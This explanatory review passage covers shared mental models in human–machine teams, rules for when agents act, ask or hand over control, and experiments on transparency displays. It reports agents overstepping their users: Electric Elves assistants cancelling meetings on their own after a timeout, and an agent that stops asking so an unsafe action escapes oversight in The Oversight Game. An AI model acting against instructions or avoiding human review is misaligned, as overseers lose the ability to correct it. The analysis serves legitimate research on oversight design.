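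Mathieu, Goodwin, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, tested the idea on 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC combat simulation. Each student rated pairs of concepts, and a network-based algorithm compared the ratings. Pairs of students with more similar models of either the task or the team worked together better and performed better. Statistically, the quality of their teamwork accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance, as the theory predicts.

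The link was probably weak. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list only one UCINET study with 56 teams, which appears to be this one because the sample size matches. They give its correlations as 0.17 with teamwork and 0.14 with performance, which could easily arise by chance with only 56 pairs.

Pooled results are stronger. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (2010), a larger meta-analysis by the same two researchers, combined 65 studies covering 3,738 teams. The table shows the average correlations, corrected for unreliable measurement. "Teamwork" here means behaviour such as planning, coordinating and backing one another up.

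| What the researchers measured | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of members' models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of members' models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Transactive memory | 0.62 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.30 means that similarity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance. The strength of the correlation also depends on the setting, and most of the true correlations should fall between 0.05 and 0.54. The margins of error for similarity and accuracy overlap, so these data can't establish which matters more.

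Transactive memory had the strongest correlations, which supports the view that teammates need compatible rather than identical knowledge. The correlations may be partly due to how researchers measure it. In one study that DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus cite as an example, members rated on a five-point scale how well they knew who knew what, and a team may rate itself highly just because it is doing well.

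The choice of method also affects similarity scores. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's measurement paper pooled 23 studies and found that similarity correlated with teamwork at 0.31 when researchers used Pathfinder and at 0.05 when they recorded no structure. Similarity was associated with better performance whichever method they used. The Pathfinder figure comes from only three studies, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine comparisons between methods.

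These correlations do not establish that making members' models more similar would improve a team. Good teamwork also produces shared models, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expect the influence to run both ways. Able or experienced people may have both good models and good results. Some of the apparent benefit of similarity may also come from accuracy, because members whose models are all accurate will have similar models. Mathieu and colleagues related the models to later teamwork, which helps establish the order of events, but they compared existing differences between pairs instead of creating them.

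Training some teams and not others gives stronger evidence of causation, but training can also add practice and confidence. Andrews and colleagues complain that many experiments on shared mental models never measure them. In one study, the researchers treated having shared displays as equivalent to having shared task models.

The findings at least extend beyond students. Lim and Klein (2006) studied 71 military combat teams in the field. Andrews and colleagues report that teams whose members had similar models of the task and of teamwork performed better, and that teams with more accurate models were also more effective.

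### What stands in for the machine's model

An autopilot or a coding agent has something that serves as a task model, since some part of it has to represent the world it acts on, but it often has no comparable model of the team. Andrews and colleagues write that an AI designed for a specific task generally makes no inferences about the people using it.

Jonker and colleagues define two models as shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to the relevant questions about the task and the team. The same measure therefore applies to people and machines, whatever a machine's model is made of. This suits the operational view of common ground, but the result depends on which questions are asked. If no question covered the nightly build, the programmer's and the agent's models would count as fully shared even if they differed about it.

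In 2017, Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams proposed a computational framework for robots. The robot stores its knowledge as logical statements, which it can report directly. It also models its human teammates, including their workload, which it estimates partly from heart rate so that it can anticipate who will need support. Gervits and colleagues later implemented the framework on several robots in a virtual task with people, and in 2020 they claimed the first empirical evidence that shared mental models benefit human–agent teams.

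Andrews and colleagues object that this work treats a shared mental model as something one teammate can have alone. Nobody can call a robot's model of its operator shared, however rich it is, without comparing it with what the operator thinks. In the experiment, the robots shared models with each other, and the researchers did not elicit the people's models. At the time of the review, no study had collected measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team, and nobody had quantitatively linked any version of the concept to better performance in such teams.

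According to the same review, an AI cannot easily complete a rating questionnaire. A language-model agent can now do so, but its ratings are themselves output and may not match what determines its deletions. It would be safer to ask the agent what it would do in particular cases, then give it those cases and compare its actions with its answers. The pilots who knew the autothrottle settings but did not act on them show that people's answers need checking too.

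### Who has to learn whom

Engineers fix much of a machine's behaviour in advance, such as when it hands over control and which commands it accepts. Andrews and colleagues argue that there is a correct set of expectations about this behaviour that the person has to adopt, so the measure is how accurately the person's expectations match what the machine does.

Measuring the programmer's understanding in the example requires two standards. He is right about whether the agent will ask to delete the folder, judged against the agent's behaviour, but wrong about whether the deletion is safe, judged against the build. A single score for how well he "understands the agent" would hide this difference.

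Several measures suit such an uneven partnership. The psychologist Nancy Cooke proposed testing team members only on their own roles, or only on one another's. In a Level 3 car, the first test would cover whether the driver knows how to take over, and the second whether the driver knows what will make the car request a takeover. Cooke found that human teams often become more accurate about one another's roles over time, and that they perform better as they do.

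The machine can also learn about the person. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goals that best explain what someone does. Robots have mostly used it to imitate people, but Andrews and colleagues suggest that a machine could use the inferred goals to predict a teammate's actions instead. The person then has to work with a machine whose behavior changes. Earlier research on automation that adapts to its user gave mixed results, and the broad consensus was that such changes should be rare and well explained, with training for the people affected. Later experiments examine how people learn where an AI makes mistakes.

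Recent work on methods suggests that researchers do not yet agree on what they are measuring. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a conference workshop proposal, lists interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting among the methods in use. Each method assumes something different about what counts as a mental model, so the results are hard to compare. For example, a user's drawing of a coding agent may show where she thinks her files go, while a prediction test shows whether she can foresee the agent's next edit.

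The proposal reports no new data, but it gives an example of a serious error. Programmers use a file called .gitignore to list what their version-control system should leave out. A user who mistakenly believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may let it send confidential data to an outside company. A test that only asked her to predict the agent's edits would not detect this mistake, because she could predict every edit correctly and still hold the false belief.

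Mental models also change with use and fade without it, so a single measurement soon goes out of date. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on people working with agents. It found that research concentrated on roles, coordination and the development of shared models, with far less on how teams form or improve over the long term.

### Inferring a mismatch from behaviour

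A driver can't fill in a questionnaire while driving, so the car would have to infer any misunderstanding from what she does. Seo and colleagues use Bayesian inference to detect misalignment between teammates' models, comparing how likely the observed behaviour would be with and without a mismatch.

Suppose a Level 2 car's lane-keeping has just switched itself off, and in 10 per cent of such cases the driver still thinks the car is steering. Call this mismatch $M$. Drivers who are mistaken leave their hands off the wheel for the next two seconds 80 per cent of the time, and drivers who have understood do so 10 per cent of the time. (All these figures are invented.) If the car detects no hands for two seconds, which is evidence $E$, then

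$$P(M \mid E) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.47.$$

The probability of a mismatch has risen from 10 to 47 per cent. Suppose the driver is also still looking at the centre screen, as 70 per cent of mistaken drivers and 20 per cent of the others do. If the two signs are independent given her belief, the probability rises to 76 per cent.

The result depends heavily on how drivers who have understood are assumed to behave. Andrews and colleagues warn that workload, stress and fatigue also affect behaviour. If tired drivers who know they are steering leave their hands off the wheel 40 per cent of the time instead of 10, the same two observations give only a 44 per cent probability that the driver has misunderstood. In more than half of the cases the car flagged, the driver would have understood but been slow to act.

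Even a correct estimate covers only what the driver believes at that moment, which is part of her situation awareness. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, treat awareness as something a team derives from its shared models. A lapse in awareness may therefore come from the model, but it may also come from a missed chime. If the same driver makes the same mistake every time the lane-keeping disengages on a bend, a faulty mental model is the likelier explanation, and a louder chime probably won't correct it.

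## Models of when a machine should act, ask or hand over

A car that estimates a 47 per cent chance that its driver is mistaken must still decide whether to alert her. Decision models use such an estimate to weigh the possible gains and losses of each option and choose between them. A driver who knew the model and its inputs could predict the choice exactly, but she usually has only a rough idea of either.

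### Two thresholds

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message she opened, it estimated the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to correct.

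Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the user on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has a goal $G$, such as scheduling a meeting. Acting ($A$) is then worth

$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G).$$

The same formula gives the value of asking and of doing nothing, each with its own utilities. Plotted against $p$, the three values are straight lines, and the best option changes where two of them cross.

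For the coding agent, let $G$ be that the programmer wants the test-data folder deleted. The utilities below are invented.

| Agent's choice | He wants it deleted | He wants to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Delete | 1 | 0 |

Doing nothing is worth $1 - 0.5p$, asking is worth 0.9 and deleting is worth $p$. The agent should therefore leave the folder alone when $p$ is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and delete when it is above 0.9. If the agent couldn't ask, it should delete the folder when $p$ is above 0.67 and otherwise leave it alone.

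Now suppose that the programmer is busy, so that interrupting him lowers the value of asking by 0.3 instead of 0.1. Asking is then worth only 0.7, and the agent should ask only when $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.7. If it is 80 per cent sure that he wants a folder gone, it will ask when he is free and delete the folder without asking when he is busy. Both choices follow from the rule, but a programmer who has seen the agent ask about such a folder will expect it to ask again.

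LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves, so they knew the rule but not the probability that the program would compare with those thresholds. In manual mode, the program could show a red tick whenever it would otherwise have stepped in, so users could learn when to expect this before letting it act.

Horvitz's rule assumes that the user's answer is useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule that also accounts for the other party's mistakes: the agent should defer when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. In the earlier example, the programmer shared the agent's mistake about the nightly build, so asking him gained nothing, however unsure the agent was, and it needed to ask the engineer instead. Deferring also tends to help most before the agent commits to a course of action, because side effects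 accumulate as it works.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply similar reasoning to language-model agents. Their agent weighs the expected gain from an answer against the user's effort in giving it, so it needs no hand-tuned confidence threshold. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, scoring up to 1.36 utility points higher when questions demanded a lot of effort from the user.

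### A question that nobody answers

An unanswered question did little harm in LookOut, because the program waited a while and then withdrew without changing the calendar. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) deals with an office where other people were waiting for the answer. The system it describes, Electric Elves, ran at a research institute of the University of Southern California in 2000. It gave each researcher a software assistant called Friday, which among other things told colleagues whether its user would be on time for a meeting.

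The first version of Friday learned from its user's earlier answers which decisions to make itself and which to pass on to the user. After passing one on, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without news. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One user's Friday then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another, which had generalised wrongly from its training examples, cancelled a meeting with the division director. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it was correctly applying a rule it had learned.

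The five-minute limit was easy to predict, but it ignored where the user was and how much harm a mistake would do. Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. If the chance of a reply stays constant from minute to minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume, the chance of an answer within the limit was 63 per cent for a user at a desk and 8 per cent for one with only the handheld.

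Scerri and colleagues replaced the limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences for passing a decision back and forth. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide before the agent takes the decision back. A step written D allows more time for the decision. For example, Friday could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, which inconveniences colleagues but gives the user longer to reply.

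### When to take a decision back

The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the person is likely to reply, what waiting costs, and what it costs to buy time. Leaving out the last of these, let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, $f(t)$ the probability density of a reply at time $t$, and $W(t)$ the total cost of waiting until then. If the agent takes the decision back at time $T$, the strategy is worth

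$$EU(T) = \int_0^T f(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A - W(T)]\int_T^\infty f(t)\,dt.$$

The first term covers replies that arrive before $T$. The second covers the cases where no reply has come and the agent decides.

Suppose that the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 6, that replies come at a steady rate of 0.5 a minute, and that waiting costs $0.25t^2$. While the agent waits, it has a chance of 0.5 a minute of gaining 4 points, so waiting is worth 2 points a minute. The cost of waiting grows by $0.5t$ a minute. The agent should take the decision back when the two are equal:

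$$0.5T = 0.5 \times (10 - 6), \qquad T = 4 \text{ minutes}.$$

This strategy is worth 8.27, compared with 6 if the agent decides at once and 8 if it waits until the person replies. The person replies within the four minutes in 86 per cent of cases.

If advance notice doubles the reply rate to 1 a minute, waiting is worth 4 points a minute, and the agent should wait up to 8 minutes instead of 4. It reaches this limit only when no reply comes. Because replies come faster, the average wait falls from 1.7 minutes to 1, the agent almost never has to take the decision back, and the value of the strategy rises to 9.50. Notice can help even if people reply no faster. If the request arrives two minutes before waiting starts to lose points, the person has a 63 per cent chance of answering by then, and the strategy is worth 9.36 at the original reply rate.

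These results depend on the penalty for each minute of waiting rising over time. If the penalty were a steady 1 point a minute, the expected benefit of waiting would always exceed it at the original reply rate, so the agent should never take the decision back. At a steady 3 points a minute, the agent should never ask. A constant reply rate also describes a driver poorly, because she needs a moment to look up and find the wheel before she can respond.

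Giving a person more time to reply is most useful when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, since the extra time makes little difference if the person is about to answer or never will. Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and calculated the best strategy for each. In 70 per cent of cases, that strategy transferred control more than once.

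### The assistant in use

The new version of Friday used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of choices under uncertainty. It calculated the best step for each of about 2,800 combinations of circumstances such as the time, the user's location and the status of the meeting. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own.

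Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier blunders recurred. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because some of the users were also the developers and there was no comparison system. The evaluation also looked at how good Friday's decisions were, rather than whether users could predict them.

Two of its observations do bear on whether users could predict what Friday would do. Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday decided that they were late and postponed the meeting. They had formed a mental model of Friday and changed their behaviour to suit it. Users also sometimes wanted a guarantee that Friday would ask them, so the researchers let them set constraints. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask in certain situations. Combining ten constraints from different users ruled out 1,180 of the 2,760 states in Friday's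 plan.

A separate calculation shows why users might want such guarantees. As the researchers raised the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, the number of situations in which Friday would ask first rose and then fell. Friday had little need to ask when the penalty was low, because mistakes did little harm, or when it was very high, because Friday could safely decide against rescheduling. A user who expected Friday to keep asking in more situations as the penalty rose would have been wrong once it was high enough.

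### The Oversight Game

These models treat the person as a source of answers that arrive sooner or later. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead treats the person as a second decision-maker. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (carry on) or "ask", and the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the person oversees, she can replace the proposed action or shut the system down. In every other case the action goes ahead, so she cannot stop an agent that doesn't ask.

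Their main result is that, under two conditions, when an agent benefits from playing instead of asking at some step, the switch cannot leave the person worse off. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's gain or loss equals the change in a single shared quantity, the potential. The second, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the part of the person's value outside the potential does not fall when the agent asks less.

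If playing does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the potential either. The change in the person's value equals the change in the potential plus a term that, under the ask-burden assumption, is not negative. So playing does not lower the person's value.

A designer can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the person the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, questions and oversight. The result then follows almost by definition, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. For this case, Overman and Bayati also prove that if some pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, the pair that does so with the least oversight is stable. Neither the agent nor the person can then reduce oversight further by changing policy alone without making an unsafe action possible.

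Arrangements can also be stable but unsafe. One example is a single step at which the agent's proposed action is unsafe. The penalties, which Overman and Bayati used in one of their tests, are 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Both players receive the reward shown.

| Agent's choice | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Play | −50 | −50.1 |
| Ask | −50.1 | −0.2 |

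The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee. But if the agent plays and the person trusts, neither can improve the outcome by changing alone. If the agent starts asking, the person still trusts it and lets it act, while a person who starts overseeing gets no question to act on. The main theorem holds here too. When the person always trusts, both are 0.1 better off if the agent stops asking, and the unsafe action goes ahead either way.

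Predictability matters in this game because the person must decide whether to oversee the agent before seeing whether it asks. An approval request on a screen is easier to handle because a programmer can read it before deciding how much attention to give it. A driver who must decide, before any chime sounds, whether to watch the road is closer to the game's situation.

In Overman and Bayati's tests, both players learned the safe arrangement. In the first test, an agent had to cross a grid without entering lava, and unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero. In the second, two language models, one of them playing the human, learned on 114 simulated tasks with tools such as email and smart locks, then faced 30 new ones. The agent asked 99.4 per cent of the time at risky points and 3.9 per cent of the time at safe ones. However, the researchers had marked the risky points and specified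 the likely harm when they built the tasks. The tests show that two programs can learn to coordinate, but not that a person would learn the same habits.

A real person's interests also won't match the agent's reward exactly. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward differs from a common one by at most $\kappa$ per step, an agent that gains by playing instead of asking can cost the person at most

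$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the price of one question in the grid test, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 40. This is a weak guarantee when the penalty for an unsafe action is 50.

### Rules known in advance

An agent can follow a fixed rule that its user has read beforehand, instead of calculating the best moment case by case. In a typical rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks the user when its estimated chance of success is too low, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds a set limit. Only the first condition, like Horvitz's rule, depends on an estimate that the user can't see.

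Current products use both kinds of trigger. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs operations inside a sandbox (a restricted working area) without asking, and asks for approval only when an operation would cross the sandbox boundary. Microsoft's Agent Framework also supports agents that ask when their confidence falls below a threshold. The sandbox boundary is probably easier to learn, because it doesn't change from task to task as confidence does.

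Another common design, described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and asks about everything else. People can predict its requests only as well as they can predict how it sorts actions into these categories. The system blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, and someone has to keep maintaining them if they are too fine.

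A fixed rule can also leave the real decision open. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports a study in which participants wrote standing rules for an agent. They chose "ask" for most of them, so many decisions came back to them while the agent was working, and they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. Such a rule makes a request foreseeable without settling the answer. (How often people approve requests in everyday use is a question for the records of deployed systems.)

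Fixed rules do have a safety advantage over optimisation. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that authorisation cannot be just another factor that a large enough benefit outweighs. Under Horvitz's rule with the utilities above, the agent deletes the folder without asking once it is more than 90 per cent sure, even if the programmer has told it to always ask.

The two approaches can be combined, as in Electric Elves, where the users' constraints limited what the calculation could choose. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for today's agents, so that users can restrict an agent's choices without specifying every action. The National Academies committee describes a related method, Playbook control, in which a person picks from a set of known behaviours, or plays, and leaves some details to the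 machine. Studies found that it reduced workload and still helped in conditions the plays weren't designed for.

A fixed rule loses more value when the cases differ more. In the worked example, a five-minute limit is worth 8.25, barely less than the 8.27 from the best limit of four minutes. But if the agent's decision is likely to be harmful and is worth −10 instead of 6, the best limit is 20 minutes, which is worth 8.00, and the five-minute rule is worth only 6.93. A rule with two limits, a short one for harmless decisions and a long one for harmful ones, would recover most of the loss and still be easy to remember.

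A simple rule was enough for one real task in Electric Elves. Fridays also ran auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and the circumstances changed little from one auction to the next. Scerri and colleagues replaced the full calculation with three lines of code and compared the two on the logs of three past auctions. The calculation had closed the auctions with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the time remaining, and the simple rule would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent remaining.

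None of the models described here adds a penalty when the person could not foresee a request. Horvitz's penalty for asking can vary with the user's attention, while Overman and Bayati use the same penalty for every question. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) penalizes demanding or poorly justified requests more heavily and also caps the number of questions. The cap lets a user know the maximum number of interruptions, but not when they will come.

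Electric Elves comes closest to modelling whether people can predict when a machine will ask. Its software assistant, Friday, gets a lower reward if its user's part in a meeting departs from what colleagues originally expected, and also if their current expectations differ from Friday's own forecast. But these expectations are about when the user will arrive, and the model has no similar term for expectations about when Friday will ask.

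Such a model could represent the benefit of foresight as a higher reply rate. If people who know the five-minute rule reply twice as fast, the rule is worth 9.49 in the original example, compared with 8.27 for perfect timing with slower replies. If knowing the rule makes no difference, the rule is worth 0.02 less than perfect timing. The doubling is an assumption, and only experiments can show how much people's replies improve when they know that a request is coming.

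## Experiments on displays of a machine's state, intent and reasons

A fixed rule makes a machine predictable only in the situations it covers. In other situations, a person has to rely on what the machine displays while it works. Researchers have tested such displays mostly in military simulations, where an operator supervises several unmanned vehicles with help from a software planning agent. They call a display more transparent if it shows more about what the agent is doing and why.

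### Three levels for one route

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which has often guided the design of these displays. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the model's three levels. Level 1 shows the agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions, Level 2 shows its reasoning, and Level 3 shows the outcomes it projects and how uncertain they are. The levels draw on Endsley's three-part definition of situation awareness.

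In this example, which uses invented figures, an operator has to send an unmanned boat to search a bay, and a planning agent recommends the northern of two routes. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1: goal and action | Goal: shortest average journey. Take the northern route at 13:40. |
| 2: reasons | North: 18 km at 18 km/h, against a current. South: 24 km at 20 km/h, no current. |
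| 3: outcomes and uncertainty | North: arrive 14:40, or 15:10 if fog forms (30 per cent chance). South: arrive 14:52. |

The northern route takes 69 minutes on average and the southern one 72, so the agent's recommendation of the northern route is correct for its goal. But if the boat has to be in place by 15:00, it has a 30 per cent chance of being late on the northern route and no chance of being late on the southern one. The operator can work this out only at Level 3.

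Level 2 helps the operator catch a different mistake, in which the agent overlooks relevant information. Suppose her map has a notice that a naval exercise has closed the northern channel. At Level 1, she can't tell whether the agent took the closure into account. Level 2 shows the agent's reasons, so she can see that the closure is missing, but only if she compares them with the map.

The levels correspond less closely to Wiener's three questions than they seem to. Level 1 shows the agent's current plan, and Level 3 forecasts what will happen to the boat if the operator accepts that plan. A display could show both without showing what would make the agent change its plan or when it will next ask her for a decision.

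*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a rival model by Lyons (2013), in which a robot also communicates what it has understood about the person, such as her fatigue and her share of the work. This is closer to a shared mental model, but experimenters have largely neglected it. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), eight of the 17 studies used Chen's model and one used Lyons's.

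### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels, and the agent's first choice was wrong in three of the eight.

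The agent made mistakes when it left out outside information, such as the commander's intent. A participant could presumably catch a mistake by noticing the omission, as the boat's operator could with the closed channel. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not, although earlier researchers had found that such gains increased both.

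*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task, in which participants defended a base with several kinds of unmanned vehicle. The first display showed only a map with the vehicles and proposed routes. The second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed the uncertainties in its plans. With the fuller displays, participants made better decisions and their trust was better calibrated. They did not report significantly more workload, but this time they responded more slowly.

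The early experiments gave conflicting results on whether showing uncertainty helps. According to Bhaskara's review, trust in Mercado and colleagues' experiment rose only when the display included uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, trust rose when the agent gave its reasons, but adding uncertainty did not raise it. Reasons and predicted outcomes also improved participants' situation awareness, but not when the display included uncertainty.

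Reasons can also be too detailed. In two of Wright and colleagues' experiments on how much of its reasoning an agent should show, additional information made operators perform worse. Bhaskara suggests that too much information may overwhelm people. However, participants in these experiments did not report higher workload or take longer to respond, and overwhelmed people probably would have. They may instead have stopped checking the display, which researchers call complacency. This could lower performance without making people feel busier.

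### Nuclear operators and ships' navigators

Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used students or other people without experience of the work. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) instead tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant control room.

Their first two experiments concerned automation that runs single parts of the plant, such as a controller or a safety interlock. The new displays showed automatic activity next to the component involved. With these displays, crews responded faster to faults and found the task less complex. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators rated their situation awareness higher when messages stated what had failed and why, but not when they stated only what had failed.

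In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the start-up procedure for the whole plant. Extra screens showed its current step, its alerts, and its past and next actions. Crews achieved their goals no more often with these screens than without them, and they detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks of their own.

The extra screens showed crews good answers to all three of Wiener's questions, but crews who could see what the agent would do next were no better at noticing that something was wrong. The screens may have drawn attention away from the plant, or a tidy list of completed steps may have made checking seem unnecessary. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the case for transparency from single components to agents.

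Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 ship navigators with a system that plans manoeuvres to avoid collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted the system's output in 16 traffic situations but did not have to steer, so the task was halfway between a reading test and real supervision. The four displays differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

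More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also offset the loss of comprehension that heavy traffic otherwise caused. But when the display included the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and plans. This delay is acceptable for a navigator with ten minutes before a crossing, but it is a greater concern for explanations given with takeover requests, when the driver may have only seconds.

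### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

The most informative recent work measures accepting correct advice separately from rejecting wrong advice, whereas an overall score combines the two. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 73 and 88 undergraduates. In each of 150 missions, participants chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. They had to compare travel time, fuel consumption and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain.

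An aid called the Recommender suggested one of the vehicles and was right 80 per cent of the time. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the aid gave each of the three criteria. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion and a bar chart of its calculations. Participants could find the aid's mistakes by comparing the chart with the map. For example, if the aid had left rain out of its calculations, the chart had no rain symbol. Some correct recommendations also contained a small error, so an error alone was not a good reason to reject the advice.

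In the first experiment, participants accepted 92 per cent of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88 per cent with the simpler one, but they did not reject wrong recommendations more often with the fuller display. In the second experiment, the fuller display again led participants to accept more correct recommendations. It also led them to decide faster, but it did not help them catch more mistakes.

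Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with four earlier experiments on much the same task. Across all six, the fuller display made participants faster and better at telling good advice from bad. It also reduced their perceived workload and raised their trust. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

It may seem odd that people can become better at telling good advice from bad without catching more bad advice. The explanation lies in how signal detection theory, the standard method here, calculates this ability. Let $H$ be the proportion of correct recommendations a person accepts and $F$ the proportion of wrong ones she accepts. The function $z$ converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. Her sensitivity $d'$ and her bias $c$ are then

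$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a more negative $c$ means a stronger tendency to agree. If participants accept 30 per cent of wrong recommendations with either display, the rise in their acceptance of correct recommendations from 88 to 92 per cent increases $d'$ from 1.70 to 1.93 and moves $c$ from −0.33 to −0.44. In 100 missions, twenty of them with wrong recommendations, they make about 88 correct decisions instead of 84, but they accept six of the wrong recommendations with either display.

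The average therefore improves while participants accept the same number of mistakes. If the fuller display also led them to accept 40 per cent of wrong advice, they would accept about three more correct recommendations and two more wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to send the wrong vehicle than to ignore good advice.

Tatasciore and colleagues also let participants choose their own display, on the theory that people who ask for reasons will read them. Participants chose the fuller display on only 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it added no waiting time. They asked for it more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. Of the 161 participants, 33 never asked for it. Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose than with either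 fixed display.

### Does a rationale inform or persuade?

These results support the common objection that showing a machine's reasons can make people more willing to accept its advice without helping them understand it better. A chart full of calculations looks like careful work even when one calculation is wrong. Reasons written by a language model could have the same effect, and they may also be inaccurate about how the model reached its decision.

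Other experiments also found that transparency can make people perform worse. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency left people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse overall at telling it from correct advice. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and colleagues in which people performed worse when they saw more of a system's rationale, but said that they understood it better. Asking people whether they understand a system is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can use an explanation of it.

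People sometimes use the extra information to catch mistakes. In one of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved both correct acceptances and correct rejections. According to *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones found that trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability led people to rely on the swarm more, whereas trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections.

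The work of Gegoff and colleagues suggests why the results differ. Before each block of missions, they told participants how reliable the aid was. More transparency helped participants reject wrong advice from a less reliable aid, but not from a highly reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants did not examine the fuller display closely when they expected the advice to be right. If so, people will use such a display least with the machines they have most reason to trust, and it can reassure them without helping them catch errors.

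People can accept more advice without being complacent. In Tatasciore and colleagues' first experiment, participants with the simpler display rejected 12 per cent of correct recommendations. Some of the extra agreement came from participants rejecting fewer of these. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether people are complacent or rejecting less good advice, so an experiment needs enough wrong recommendations, with faults that participants could find in the display.

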